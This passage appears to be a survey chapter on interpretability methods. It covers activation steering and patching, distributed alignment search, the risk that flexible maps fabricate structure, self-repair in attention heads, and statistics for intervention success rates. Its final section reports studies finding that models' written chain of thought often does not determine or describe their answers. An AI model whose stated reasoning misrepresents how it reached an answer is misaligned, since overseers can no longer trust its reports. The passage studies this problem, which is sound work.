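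Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested how much steering strength alone can achieve with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Qwen model's task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model's was to translate English into Spanish. The researchers shuffled the examples in each prompt so that they no longer demonstrated the task, then tried to restore the right answer by editing the last token's activation. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

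| Edit at one layer | Qwen: share of the reference effect | Llama: share of the reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the unshuffled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked only at a size that the model never produces there. Its success was specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen, where several other structured directions of the same length worked as well or better, with 61 to 67% of the reference effect.

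But the natural activation also failed at that layer. The model may represent the task at other tokens or assemble it later, so the experiment doesn't show that the function vector has the wrong direction. The experiment also covers only one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues chose each layer because steering worked well there.

The other experiment shows that an edit of natural size can be enough to change the model's next step. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They shifted the model's internal representation of this bit by the average difference between the representations of its two values, without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91%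 in another, compared with about 2% for an edit in a random subspace. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match.

To help judge whether a swap between "spider" and "ant" produces a state the model could reach by itself, researchers can compare the size of the edit with the difference between the model's internal states in unedited spider and ant runs. They can also report how often the swap succeeds at several edit strengths. If the answer changes only when the edit is many times larger than the natural difference, the swap provides little evidence that the model ordinarily uses the edited direction.

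### A natural activation in an unfamiliar run

Even a whole activation copied from a real ant prompt enters a run in which other parts of the model are still processing a sentence about webs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how this affects patching. Let Y(p, q) be the right answer's lead when the model reads prompt p but one component has its value from prompt q. With a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one, the interaction is

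INT = [Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)] − [Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)].

The first bracket is the component's effect in the clean run, and the second is its effect in the corrupted run. If they differ, the effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

When GPT-2 had to choose who receives something, restoring one of its name-copying heads in the corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.575, but corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the lead by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was −2.281, nearly as large as the first effect. The head ranked first in importance among the model's attention heads by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

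Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and K measures how sharply the later layers' response curves. If the later layers respond linearly, K is zero and there is no interaction, however different the prompts are. Otherwise, the interaction is small when the prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two patching directions ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With the less similar prompts in the task about names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

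The interaction can also test an intermediate inference. Suppose one prompt describes a spider, the other describes an ant, both ask for the number of legs, and the answer depends only on the intermediate that the researcher patches. Each patch then fully reproduces the other prompt's result, so the two brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. A large interaction would mean that something else in the run, such as the mention of webs, still affects the answer. An interaction of zero wouldn't prove that the answer depends only on the intermediate, because two separate routes whose effects add up would also give zero. The test takes four runs and requires a real source prompt, which a J-lens swap doesn't have.

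## Does the search for a concept find structure or create it?

Before researchers can swap a concept, they have to find its representation. Many methods do this by trying candidates and keeping whichever gives the predicted answers. The more candidates a method can try, the more likely it is to find one that works for reasons unrelated to the model's ordinary computation. In Liu and Chen's experiments, for example, distributed alignment search (DAS) often used planted pathways. A flexible enough search might make any network appear to implement any algorithm, and a successful swap would then be no evidence about the model.

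Philosophers met this problem earlier, when debating what makes a physical system carry out a computation. One early proposal was that it does so if some mapping matches its successive states to those of the computation. Critics replied that, with no limits on the mapping, almost any system carries out almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer causal abstraction as a stricter criterion, because the match must also hold under interventions. They acknowledge that this criterion does not settle which mappings to allow, and that lax rules may lead researchers to attribute too many representations to a system.

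### A map that already contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interventions alone do not remove the problem. Their theorem concerns the alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activation into new coordinates. The researcher assigns some coordinates to a variable, swaps them, and converts the result back. In DAS, the map is a rotation. If the map may be any invertible function, some map gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm that solves the task, provided that:

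- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it;
- the network is large enough to give every variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer;
- the network itself solves the task.

These conditions are weak. For instance, the paper proves that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely meets the second one, if we ignore rounding.

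The proof builds a map that works as a lookup table. It gives each ordinary activation a list of code numbers, chosen so that any single number identifies the input. The web prompt might become (17, 17) and a prompt about anthills (42, 42). If the first coordinate stands for the animal, swapping it from the anthill prompt into the web prompt gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can convert it into any unused activation. The two numbers identify the source and the base, so they determine the algorithm's prediction, here 6. Some unused activation leads to 6, and the map sends (42, 17) to it. This works for every other pair too, because there are only countably many combinations and uncountably many activations. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers algorithms with several variables.

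Such a map would work just as well for an absurd algorithm that answers "Tuesday" whenever someone replaces the animal, because the map contains all the information about what should happen after a swap.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on the four-object task, where a network decides whether the first two objects match if and only if the last two do. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality checks fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network represents them. But when the team replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

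The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying who receives something. The variable was the order of the two names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

Even the flexible maps stayed near 50% when testing the hypothesis that the four-object network stores the first object. The map could not exceed 55% on its own training swaps when there were 1.28 million of them, but it exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000. The team concludes that the reversible network used as the map was too small to memorize the larger set. The risk that a search creates the structure it reports therefore depends on the map's capacity relative to the amount of data.

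### Linear maps can also join unrelated directions

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy as it learned. But this remedy assumes that models encode the relevant variables linearly, and there is good evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a search limited to linear maps may miss real variables, but allowing non-linear maps may produce variables that the model doesn't have.

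A search restricted to linear maps can also create a concept rather than find one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect this choice.

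Let the base be "The man next to the counter", with the activation (−2, −1), and the source "The woman next to the counter", with (2, −1). The source minus the base is (4, 0). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) to the base:

(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).

The second entry now has its plural value, so the model continues with "are". Someone who looked only at the swap would conclude that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb.

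Makelov and colleagues constructed a similar case, but their swap had to activate a dormant direction. This swap sets the second entry to a value that occurs in every plural sentence, so later layers process it normally, and checks for unusual activity there would probably find nothing wrong. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A search on the spider prompt could similarly connect a direction that only distinguishes web prompts from anthill prompts to one that promotes "6".

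### New inputs and simpler maps

A map that works like a lookup table fails on inputs it does not contain, so a researcher can check for this by testing the map on new inputs. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This fits the control by Wu and colleagues, in which the IIA for a LLaMA with random weights fell to 0 on new kinds of prompt.

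Geiger, Harding and Icard also favor this approach, arguing that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. However, the new inputs must differ enough from the old ones. The score of over 80% on the random four-object network came from new inputs, but they were drawn in the same way as the map's training data. New sentences might also fail to expose a parasite feature. If one direction distinguishes gender in all sentences and another controls the verb in all sentences, the false connection between them will generalize.

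Another option is to treat the map's complexity as part of the claim. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the model had begun to learn the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. A researcher could report the simplest map that works and compare it with the simplest one that works on a random network. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who train probes never settled the same question about how powerful a probe should be.

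### Several explanations for the same network

Even if every swap succeeds, a different algorithm may pass its own tests just as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that shows how this can happen, again using the task with four objects. Suppose a network stores two values:

- d₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise;
- d₂, which is the final answer, ready for output.

We can redescribe the network's state with b₁ = d₁ and with b₂, which is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Then b₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In this description, the network has checked whether each pair matches but has not yet compared the results.

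Suppose both pairs match, so that d₁, d₂, b₁ and b₂ are all 1, and a swap replaces b₁ with 0, taken from an input whose first pair does not match. The algorithm predicts the answer 0, because only one pair now matches. In the original variables, (b₁, b₂) = (0, 1) corresponds to (d₁, d₂) = (0, 0). The network does answer 0, but the swap has overwritten the stored answer as well as the check. Under this redescription, swaps cannot be used to distinguish an intermediate step from a finished answer. A linear map cannot make this conversion, which is one reason to restrict the search to linear maps.

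*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Méloux and colleagues documented this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, finding that many algorithms can align with the same network.

For a case where the right answer is known, Sutter and colleagues used two ways of writing the same logical formula:

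(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C).

An algorithm that follows the left side computes "A and B" and "B and C", and answers "true" if either is true. One that follows the right side computes "B" and "A or C", and answers "true" only if both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer without a swap, but a swap can make their answers differ. Suppose A, B and C are all false in the base, and A and B are true in the source. Swapping "A and B" changes the left-hand algorithm's answer to "true". Swapping either intermediate of the right-hand algorithm leaves its answer "false", because the other intermediate is still false.

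The team trained one network to use each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had a perfect or nearly perfect IIA in the second layer, where the training had placed the variables. The wrong one scored about 0.75 on one network and 0.65 on the other. With non-linear maps, this difference almost vanished.

The spider prompt has a simpler version of this ambiguity. The intermediate concept might be "spider", which the swap replaces with "ant", or it might be "arachnid", which the swap replaces with "insect". Either way, the swap should change the answer from 8 to 6. To distinguish the two hypotheses, a researcher would have to ask the model something that depends on the particular animal, such as whether it spins webs.

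### Where a hypothesis holds

An intermediate IIA is particularly hard to interpret because it may reflect either random failures or a hypothesis that is right for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these possibilities. They draw a graph with one point for each input that the model answers correctly, and connect two points if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. Then they look for a group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

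They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time. At one location, the hypothesis that the network stores the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph revealed two groups, depending on whether "P and Q" was true, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. A location that stores only R would behave in this way. If P, Q and R are independent, we can calculate what such a location would score:

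| Value of "P and Q" | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| False in base and source | 9/16 | 100% |
| True in base and source | 1/16 | 100% |
| True in only one of them | 6/16 | 50% |
| All pairs | 16/16 | 81% |

The average of 81% is close to the observed 78%, even though the location does not store the answer. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure and recovered the intermediate "P and Q", then its parts. They concluded that the network uses "(P and Q) or R" and not the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

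Another test used a small Gemma model that had to retrieve an item from a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the item by its position in the list. Only 24% of the possible connections existed. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three positions and the last one, and failed for those in between. A classifier using features of the model's activations picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

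A group with a high score can also be uninformative. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace that DAS found for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. The groups with a high IIA, about 98%, corresponded almost exactly to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities share a language, the swap is predicted to change nothing, so a swap with no effect counts as a success. Geiger and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by requiring at least one swap in the group to change the label. The result for positions in a list is more convincing because that group contains several different values of the variable.

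### Testing the scores on systems with known structure

Researchers also need to know whether a score distinguishes correct explanations from wrong ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose high-level explanations are uncontroversial. The researchers also altered either the system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched, and checked whether each score detected the mismatch.

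Only causal scores reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If an explanation omits a part, it implies that changing that part makes no difference. For the spider prompt, testing this would mean altering activations that supposedly have nothing to do with the animal or the question, and checking that the answer stays at 8. IIA includes no such test. It also checks only the output, so IIA can be perfect even when the intermediate variables do not behave as the algorithm requires.

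Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error, which averages the mismatch between the algorithm and the translated state of the system over many interventions, including some on the omitted parts. It passed every test on all ten systems, and its value could stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. But the researchers built the map between each system and its explanation by hand, so the benchmark shows which scores work when the map is sound. It doesn't show whether they would detect a map that a flexible search had fitted to produce a good score.

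### How certain is a success rate?

Interpretability researchers often report a success rate without saying how much it might change with another sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the rate as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of independent trials, n, in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

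√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average. For 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, this requires 738 trials. The 192 trials in Anthropic's experiment would give a margin of about ten points, and even that is optimistic, because the trials reuse the same sixteen concepts and are not independent.

Researchers also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which invalidates the formula. Asiaee gives a wider margin that remains valid however often they check. After 738 trials, the simplest version of this margin is about eleven points instead of five. With a version that adapts to how much the results vary, Asiaee's experiments needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials to reach a conclusion. Researchers can also test suspected failures more often, as long as they weight the results to compensate.

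Asiaee applied the method to networks that classify handwritten digits and to the mechanism GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something. The method confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support. The results also depended on which interventions the researcher sampled. Swapping a tenth of the variables at a time tests a weaker claim than swapping half of them.

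These guarantees concern sampling error, so a map that works as a lookup table could still receive a certified score of nearly 100% on the population it was built for.

### Directions that nobody fitted to the swap

J-lens directions avoid much of this problem because they aren't fitted to the results of swaps. The same "France" vector is used on every prompt, so it can't store a separate answer for each one. Each trial at the basic strength therefore tests a prediction, and the 70% success rate on two-hop prompts is better evidence than a perfect score from a map fitted to those prompts.

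A flexible map can score perfectly even on a network with random weights. Such a network also has J-lens directions, but it has learned nothing about how many legs an ant has, so swapping "spider" for "ant" should produce 6 no more often than chance. This control would be easy to run.

The Anthropic team made some choices that could act as a smaller search, such as the range of layers, the categories of concept and whether to double the strength. Researchers can guard against this by fixing these choices before testing new prompts.

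Even then, a swap could succeed through a leaked answer or a retrieval that the model was not using. A direction's label is also only a hypothesis about what the direction represents. For example, the "France" direction also changed a Gemma model's answer about Germany.

Researchers can train DAS on some prompts and compare the direction it finds with the J-lens direction for the same concept. Makelov and colleagues did a similar check in GPT-2, comparing a DAS direction with one they had computed separately. If DAS had merely found a direction that happened to work, the two would be unlikely to match. A mismatch would be less informative, because the J-lens averages over many contexts and may miss the direction that matters on a particular kind of prompt.

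## What failed and partial swaps show

A swap can fail even when the model depends on the concept, just as it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's ordinary computation. Suppose a researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" and the model still answers 8 instead of 6. Perhaps the answer didn't depend on "spider". But the researcher may have replaced only part of the concept, changed it after the later layers had already read it, or changed it at one token while the model read it from another. Or the model may have reached 8 by a second route.

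A swap often fails because of the tool used to make it. In Huang and Wang's Canadian flag test, someone who swapped only the directions for the countries' names would have wrongly concluded that the model's answer, the capital, did not depend on the country it had inferred.

### Redundant copies

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses two small circuits to show how redundancy hides dependence. Suppose components A and B both represent the spider, and a later component produces the answer 8. The later component needs both A and B in an AND circuit, but only one of them in an OR circuit.

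| Replaced with "ant" | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 8 is lost | 8 remains |
| B only | 8 is lost | 8 remains |
| A and B | 8 is lost | 8 is lost |

A researcher who changes one part of the OR circuit at a time will conclude that neither part matters, although together they produce the answer. Restoring one part at a time in a corrupted run instead misses the parts of an AND circuit, because the answer needs both. According to the guide, AND circuits are likely where one component depends on another's output, and OR circuits are likely where components work in parallel.

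A concept swap alters an intact run, so it can miss an OR circuit. Anthropic swaps at every token position and across many layers, which reduces this risk, but only for copies of the concept that the model stores along the same direction.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate, where each part contributes to the total. Suppose the answer 8 scores 3 units higher than 6, and swapping either A or B reduces that lead by 2. One swap leaves 8 ahead by 1, and both together put 6 ahead by 1. A researcher who looks only at the top answer can't distinguish this from an OR circuit, but one who looks at the scores can, because a single swap changes the lead only in the ADDER circuit.

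Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, and that these causes are common in neural networks. For example, developers can remove many of a trained network's weights without hurting its performance much. The paper also discusses preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent.

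### Self-repair

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small while studying how it completes sentences about two people. When they removed the main name-copying attention heads, other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues reported a similar response that year, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair more systematically and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

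*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup attention heads can mask the effect of deleting the main ones. In GPT-2 Small, the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Deleting the three main heads changed this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

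They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact model. Their method therefore compares the effect of deleting each head before and after removing the main heads. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

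Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements true or false, and changed one or two "core" neurons by a measured dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its ordinary value, and at λ = −1 it has its value from a partner statement with the opposite verdict, which is a full swap. Within this range, they found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

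E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight to the core. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −2, it contributes −1 in the ordinary run, 1 at the midpoint and 3 after a full swap. It looks like a backup that has switched on, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. This suggests that when a swap is made at a single component, counterweights may push the answer back towards its old value as the core moves towards the new one.

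The full swap reduced the correct verdict's average lead by 53 to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the effect, but that estimate seems too high. If the core alone determined the verdict, a full swap would reverse the lead, a fall of 200%. A fall of about half leaves the original verdict ahead on average, which suggests that most of its support came from outside the core.

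Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress the predicted word gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads changed the suppressing heads' contribution, as the counterweight account would predict, but did not reproduce the backup heads' response.

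Most of this evidence comes from deleting components. Unlike a deletion, a swap gives the model another concept to use, so these studies do not show how often self-repair makes swaps fail.

### Too late or in the wrong place

A transformer runs each layer once, in order. Suppose layers 20 to 30 retrieve numbers of legs, and the model identifies the spider only at layer 35. A lens will show "spider" there, but no remaining layer can use it to retrieve the 8, so replacing it with "ant" will not change the answer.

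Biran and colleagues proposed in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that models get some two-hop questions wrong because they resolve the intermediate too late for the layers that hold the second fact. They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives those layers a chance to use the resolved intermediate. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting improvement as early evidence that models resolve the hops in order.

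A swap can also fail because the researcher makes it at too late a layer. In the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, swapping the state at the city's name worked only before about layer 25. A swap made too early, before the model has computed the concept, can fail too. A failure at one layer and one token is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network.

Liu and colleagues question whether models always resolve the hops in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that link two, three or four facts, and analyzed the questions for which the models got both the final answer and every separate fact right. To find out when the model represented each intermediate, they copied an activation into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the activation represented. They recorded the earliest layer at which the description named the intermediate or the answer.

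| Model | Linked facts | First intermediate, read at the subject | Answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

These are average layers, counted from the bottom of the network. For Llama's four-fact questions, the answer appeared before even the first intermediate. For three-fact questions, the answer appeared before the second intermediate in both models. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They found none in two-fact questions. GPT-J's averages for four-fact questions also show none, though they come from only 42 questions.

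They suggest that the wording of a long question can bring a likely answer to mind before the model has worked through the chain. To test whether this early recall affects the output, they ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the representation of its subject. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured the fall in the right answer's probability:

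effect = P(normal run) − P(run with the copied activation).

In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama, the last few tokens mattered much less than the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on early recall. But noise destroys whatever an activation contains, so the test shows that these activations matter, not that they matter because they contain the recalled answer.

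The spider prompt is a two-hop question, so inversion is not a direct objection to it. On longer questions, swapping the first intermediate concept might fail because the model has already recalled an answer from the rest of the wording.

### When the same edit works on another question

A failed swap is stronger evidence that an answer doesn't depend on the swapped concept if the same edit succeeds on a different question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes this comparison in its experiments with Spanish passages. The edit changed Claude's answers to questions about the passage, so it evidently inserted a representation of "French" that Claude could use, but it did not change how Claude continued the passage.

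But the team made this edit only at the question's tokens. The passage was still in Spanish, so Claude could have taken the language directly from its words. The result shows that the continuation doesn't depend on "Spanish" at the edited tokens. It is weaker evidence about how Claude represents the language in the passage itself.

This objection doesn't apply to the line-length experiment, where the edit covered every position. The edit changed the count Claude stated but not where it broke the line. No number words appeared in the lens while Claude continued the text. When the team asked for the count, number words appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and at more when the question was about the count's first letter. Claude therefore seems to put the count into this form only when a question requires it.

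The team describes continuing a text as automatic and answering questions about it as flexible. They add that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the representations the lens captures. The claim that automatic tasks bypass these representations would then be true by definition, so the experiments are informative only if researchers decide in advance which tasks count as automatic.

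### No predicted answers in 384 trials

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, found a similar gap between what a model can report and what it uses. They showed models pictures of a room and described changes to it. For example, if a picture shows one cabinet and the instructions add two and then three more, the final count is six. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right initial count in 100 of 160 cases, but got the final count wrong in 50 of those. When they stated the initial count in the prompt, it got all 50 final counts right.

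They then ran an interchange experiment on text-only versions of such problems. In one pair, the base problem had an intermediate count of 2 and a second step that added 3. The source problem had an intermediate count of 12 and a final answer of 11. If the swap moved only the intermediate count, the model should answer

12 + 3 = 15.

An answer of 11 would mean the swap had copied the source's final answer, and 12 would mean the model had repeated the inserted count without applying the next step. An answer of 5, which is what the unaltered base problem gives, would mean the swap had not changed the answer.

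In each trial, Zhang and Lu replaced the output of one layer at one token. They ran 384 trials, covering 16 pairs of problems, eight layers and three positions. None gave the predicted answer, and only 13 changed the answer at all. The average probability of the predicted answer barely changed. Putting the model's own activations back in the same way left all 128 answers unchanged, so the procedure itself did no damage.

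These swap results are good evidence that no single activation tested was enough to carry the intermediate count into the next step. The model may still compute the count but spread it over several tokens, or recompute it from the first instruction at later tokens. It might also combine the two instructions into one and never compute the intermediate count.

The trials are also repeated tests of the same 16 pairs. At any one layer and position, 0 successes out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. Patching the prompt's final token after the last layer would be a useful additional check, because it must produce the source's answer if the procedure works. The latest position tested came before the formatting instructions at the end of the prompt. Zhang and Lu limit their own conclusion to swaps of a single token.

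### Reading a success rate of 70%

The J-lens swaps succeeded in 70% of two-hop trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Perhaps the models use the intermediate to answer 70% of the questions and answer the rest some other way. Perhaps they always use the intermediate, but the swap replaces it properly only 70% of the time. Or perhaps every answer depends only partly on the intermediate, and the swap succeeds when its effect is large enough.

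A success rate cannot show whether a swap failed because its effect was too small or because the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate inference. Suppose the old answer leads the new one by 1 unit on one question, 2 on the next, and so on up to 10. A swap that reduces every lead by 7.5 units changes seven of the ten answers. A swap that reduces the lead by 20 units on those seven questions and has no effect on the other three also changes seven. All ten answers depend equally on the intermediate inference in the first case, but three don't depend on it at all in the second.

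Researchers could separate the explanations by trying many replacements on each question and measuring the change in the scores.

| Explanation | Pattern across replacements | Change in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of questions | Some questions almost always change, others almost never | Large on some questions, near zero on others |
| Imprecise tools | Failures follow particular concepts, whatever the question | Larger with better directions for the same concepts |
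| Partial dependence | Questions with a small initial lead change most often | Moderate on nearly every question |

Real results may combine all three patterns. For example, low workspace loading predicts failure both when the model doesn't use a concept and when the lens captures it badly.

Researchers can check a swap by asking the model to name the concept afterwards. If it says "spider", the swap has failed to replace the concept. If it says "ant" but still gives eight legs, it becomes more likely that the model has a second route to the answer. But this check can mislead, because the simple swap on the Canadian flag changed the country the model named but not the capital.

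Geometric similarity is not a safe check either, because a replacement can closely resemble the model's own activations and still be useless to later layers. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated activations from one small model into the format of another. The translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the second model's own activations, but inserting them cut its accuracy from an already very low 8.8% to 0.3%, or to 0.8% when the researchers also corrected their length. Inserting the second model's own activations in the same way left accuracy at 8.8%.

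To test for partial dependence, researchers can weaken the suspected second route and repeat the swap. On the spider prompt, they might block information from passing directly from the words "spins webs" to the last token, while leaving the representation of the animal intact. If swaps that had failed now succeed, the direct route was probably preserving the original answer. They would also need to check that the model still answers 8 with the block but no swap, since the block alone could disrupt the answer.

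A 100% success rate is not always the right standard, because a swap to "crab" cannot produce 10 if the model does not know how many legs a crab has. In experiments by Wang and Reid, swaps succeeded on 52% of two-hop prompts in Qwen, 29% in Ouro and 6% in another looped model. The unmodified models answered 63%, 48% and 28% of the prompts correctly. Dividing each success rate by the model's accuracy gives roughly 82%, 60% and 21%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a model that knows the original answer may not know the replacement's. But they suggest that limited knowledge explains much of Qwen's shortfall and much less of the third model's.

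For Claude, the Anthropic team compared changes in the answers' probabilities on the trials where the swap succeeded. The same comparison on the failed trials would be more useful for choosing between the explanations. If the expected new answer almost became the most likely one on most of those trials, the model may depend partly on the concept, or the edit may have been too weak. If the probabilities didn't change, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the swap may have missed the concept entirely.

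## From an internal step to the reasoning a model states

A successful swap does not show that a model's chain of thought describes how it reached its answer. Suppose a model writes, "The animal that spins webs is a spider, and spiders have eight legs," and then answers 8.

The answer might depend on the model's internal representation of the spider. It might also depend on the written word "spider", which becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards. The written sentence may also be faithful, which for a chain of thought, as opposed to a researcher's explanation, means that it describes the internal step. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a model could infer "spider" internally and answer from that, so that the written sentence is accurate but has no effect on the answer. Or it could take the answer from the written word after arriving at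 that word in a way it never mentions.

### Editing the written step

A researcher can run a similar test on a model's written reasoning by editing the words instead of the activations. The researcher lets the model write its reasoning, replaces "spider" with "ant", deletes everything after that word, and has the model continue. If the model now answers 6 instead of 8, its answer depended on the written word.

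In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues corrupted or cut short the reasoning that models had written and found that, on many tasks, the models still reached the same conclusions. *Post Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a similar 2023 experiment in which Gao changed a number in the working by up to 3 and some GPT models still solved the problem.

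In more recent tests, researchers also predict what the new answer should be. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the written steps. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight items true or false, and the grade is their weighted sum. In another, it traces the variables in a short program and then gives the program's output. The team changed an item or a variable and asked the model for the result again.

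Across twelve models, the share of consistent cases fell by roughly 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks when the team also required the answer to follow the edit. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the drop varied widely by task. Its grade matched its own marks in 83% of cases, and matched them both before and after the edit in 70%. For the computer programs, those figures were 74% and 16%.

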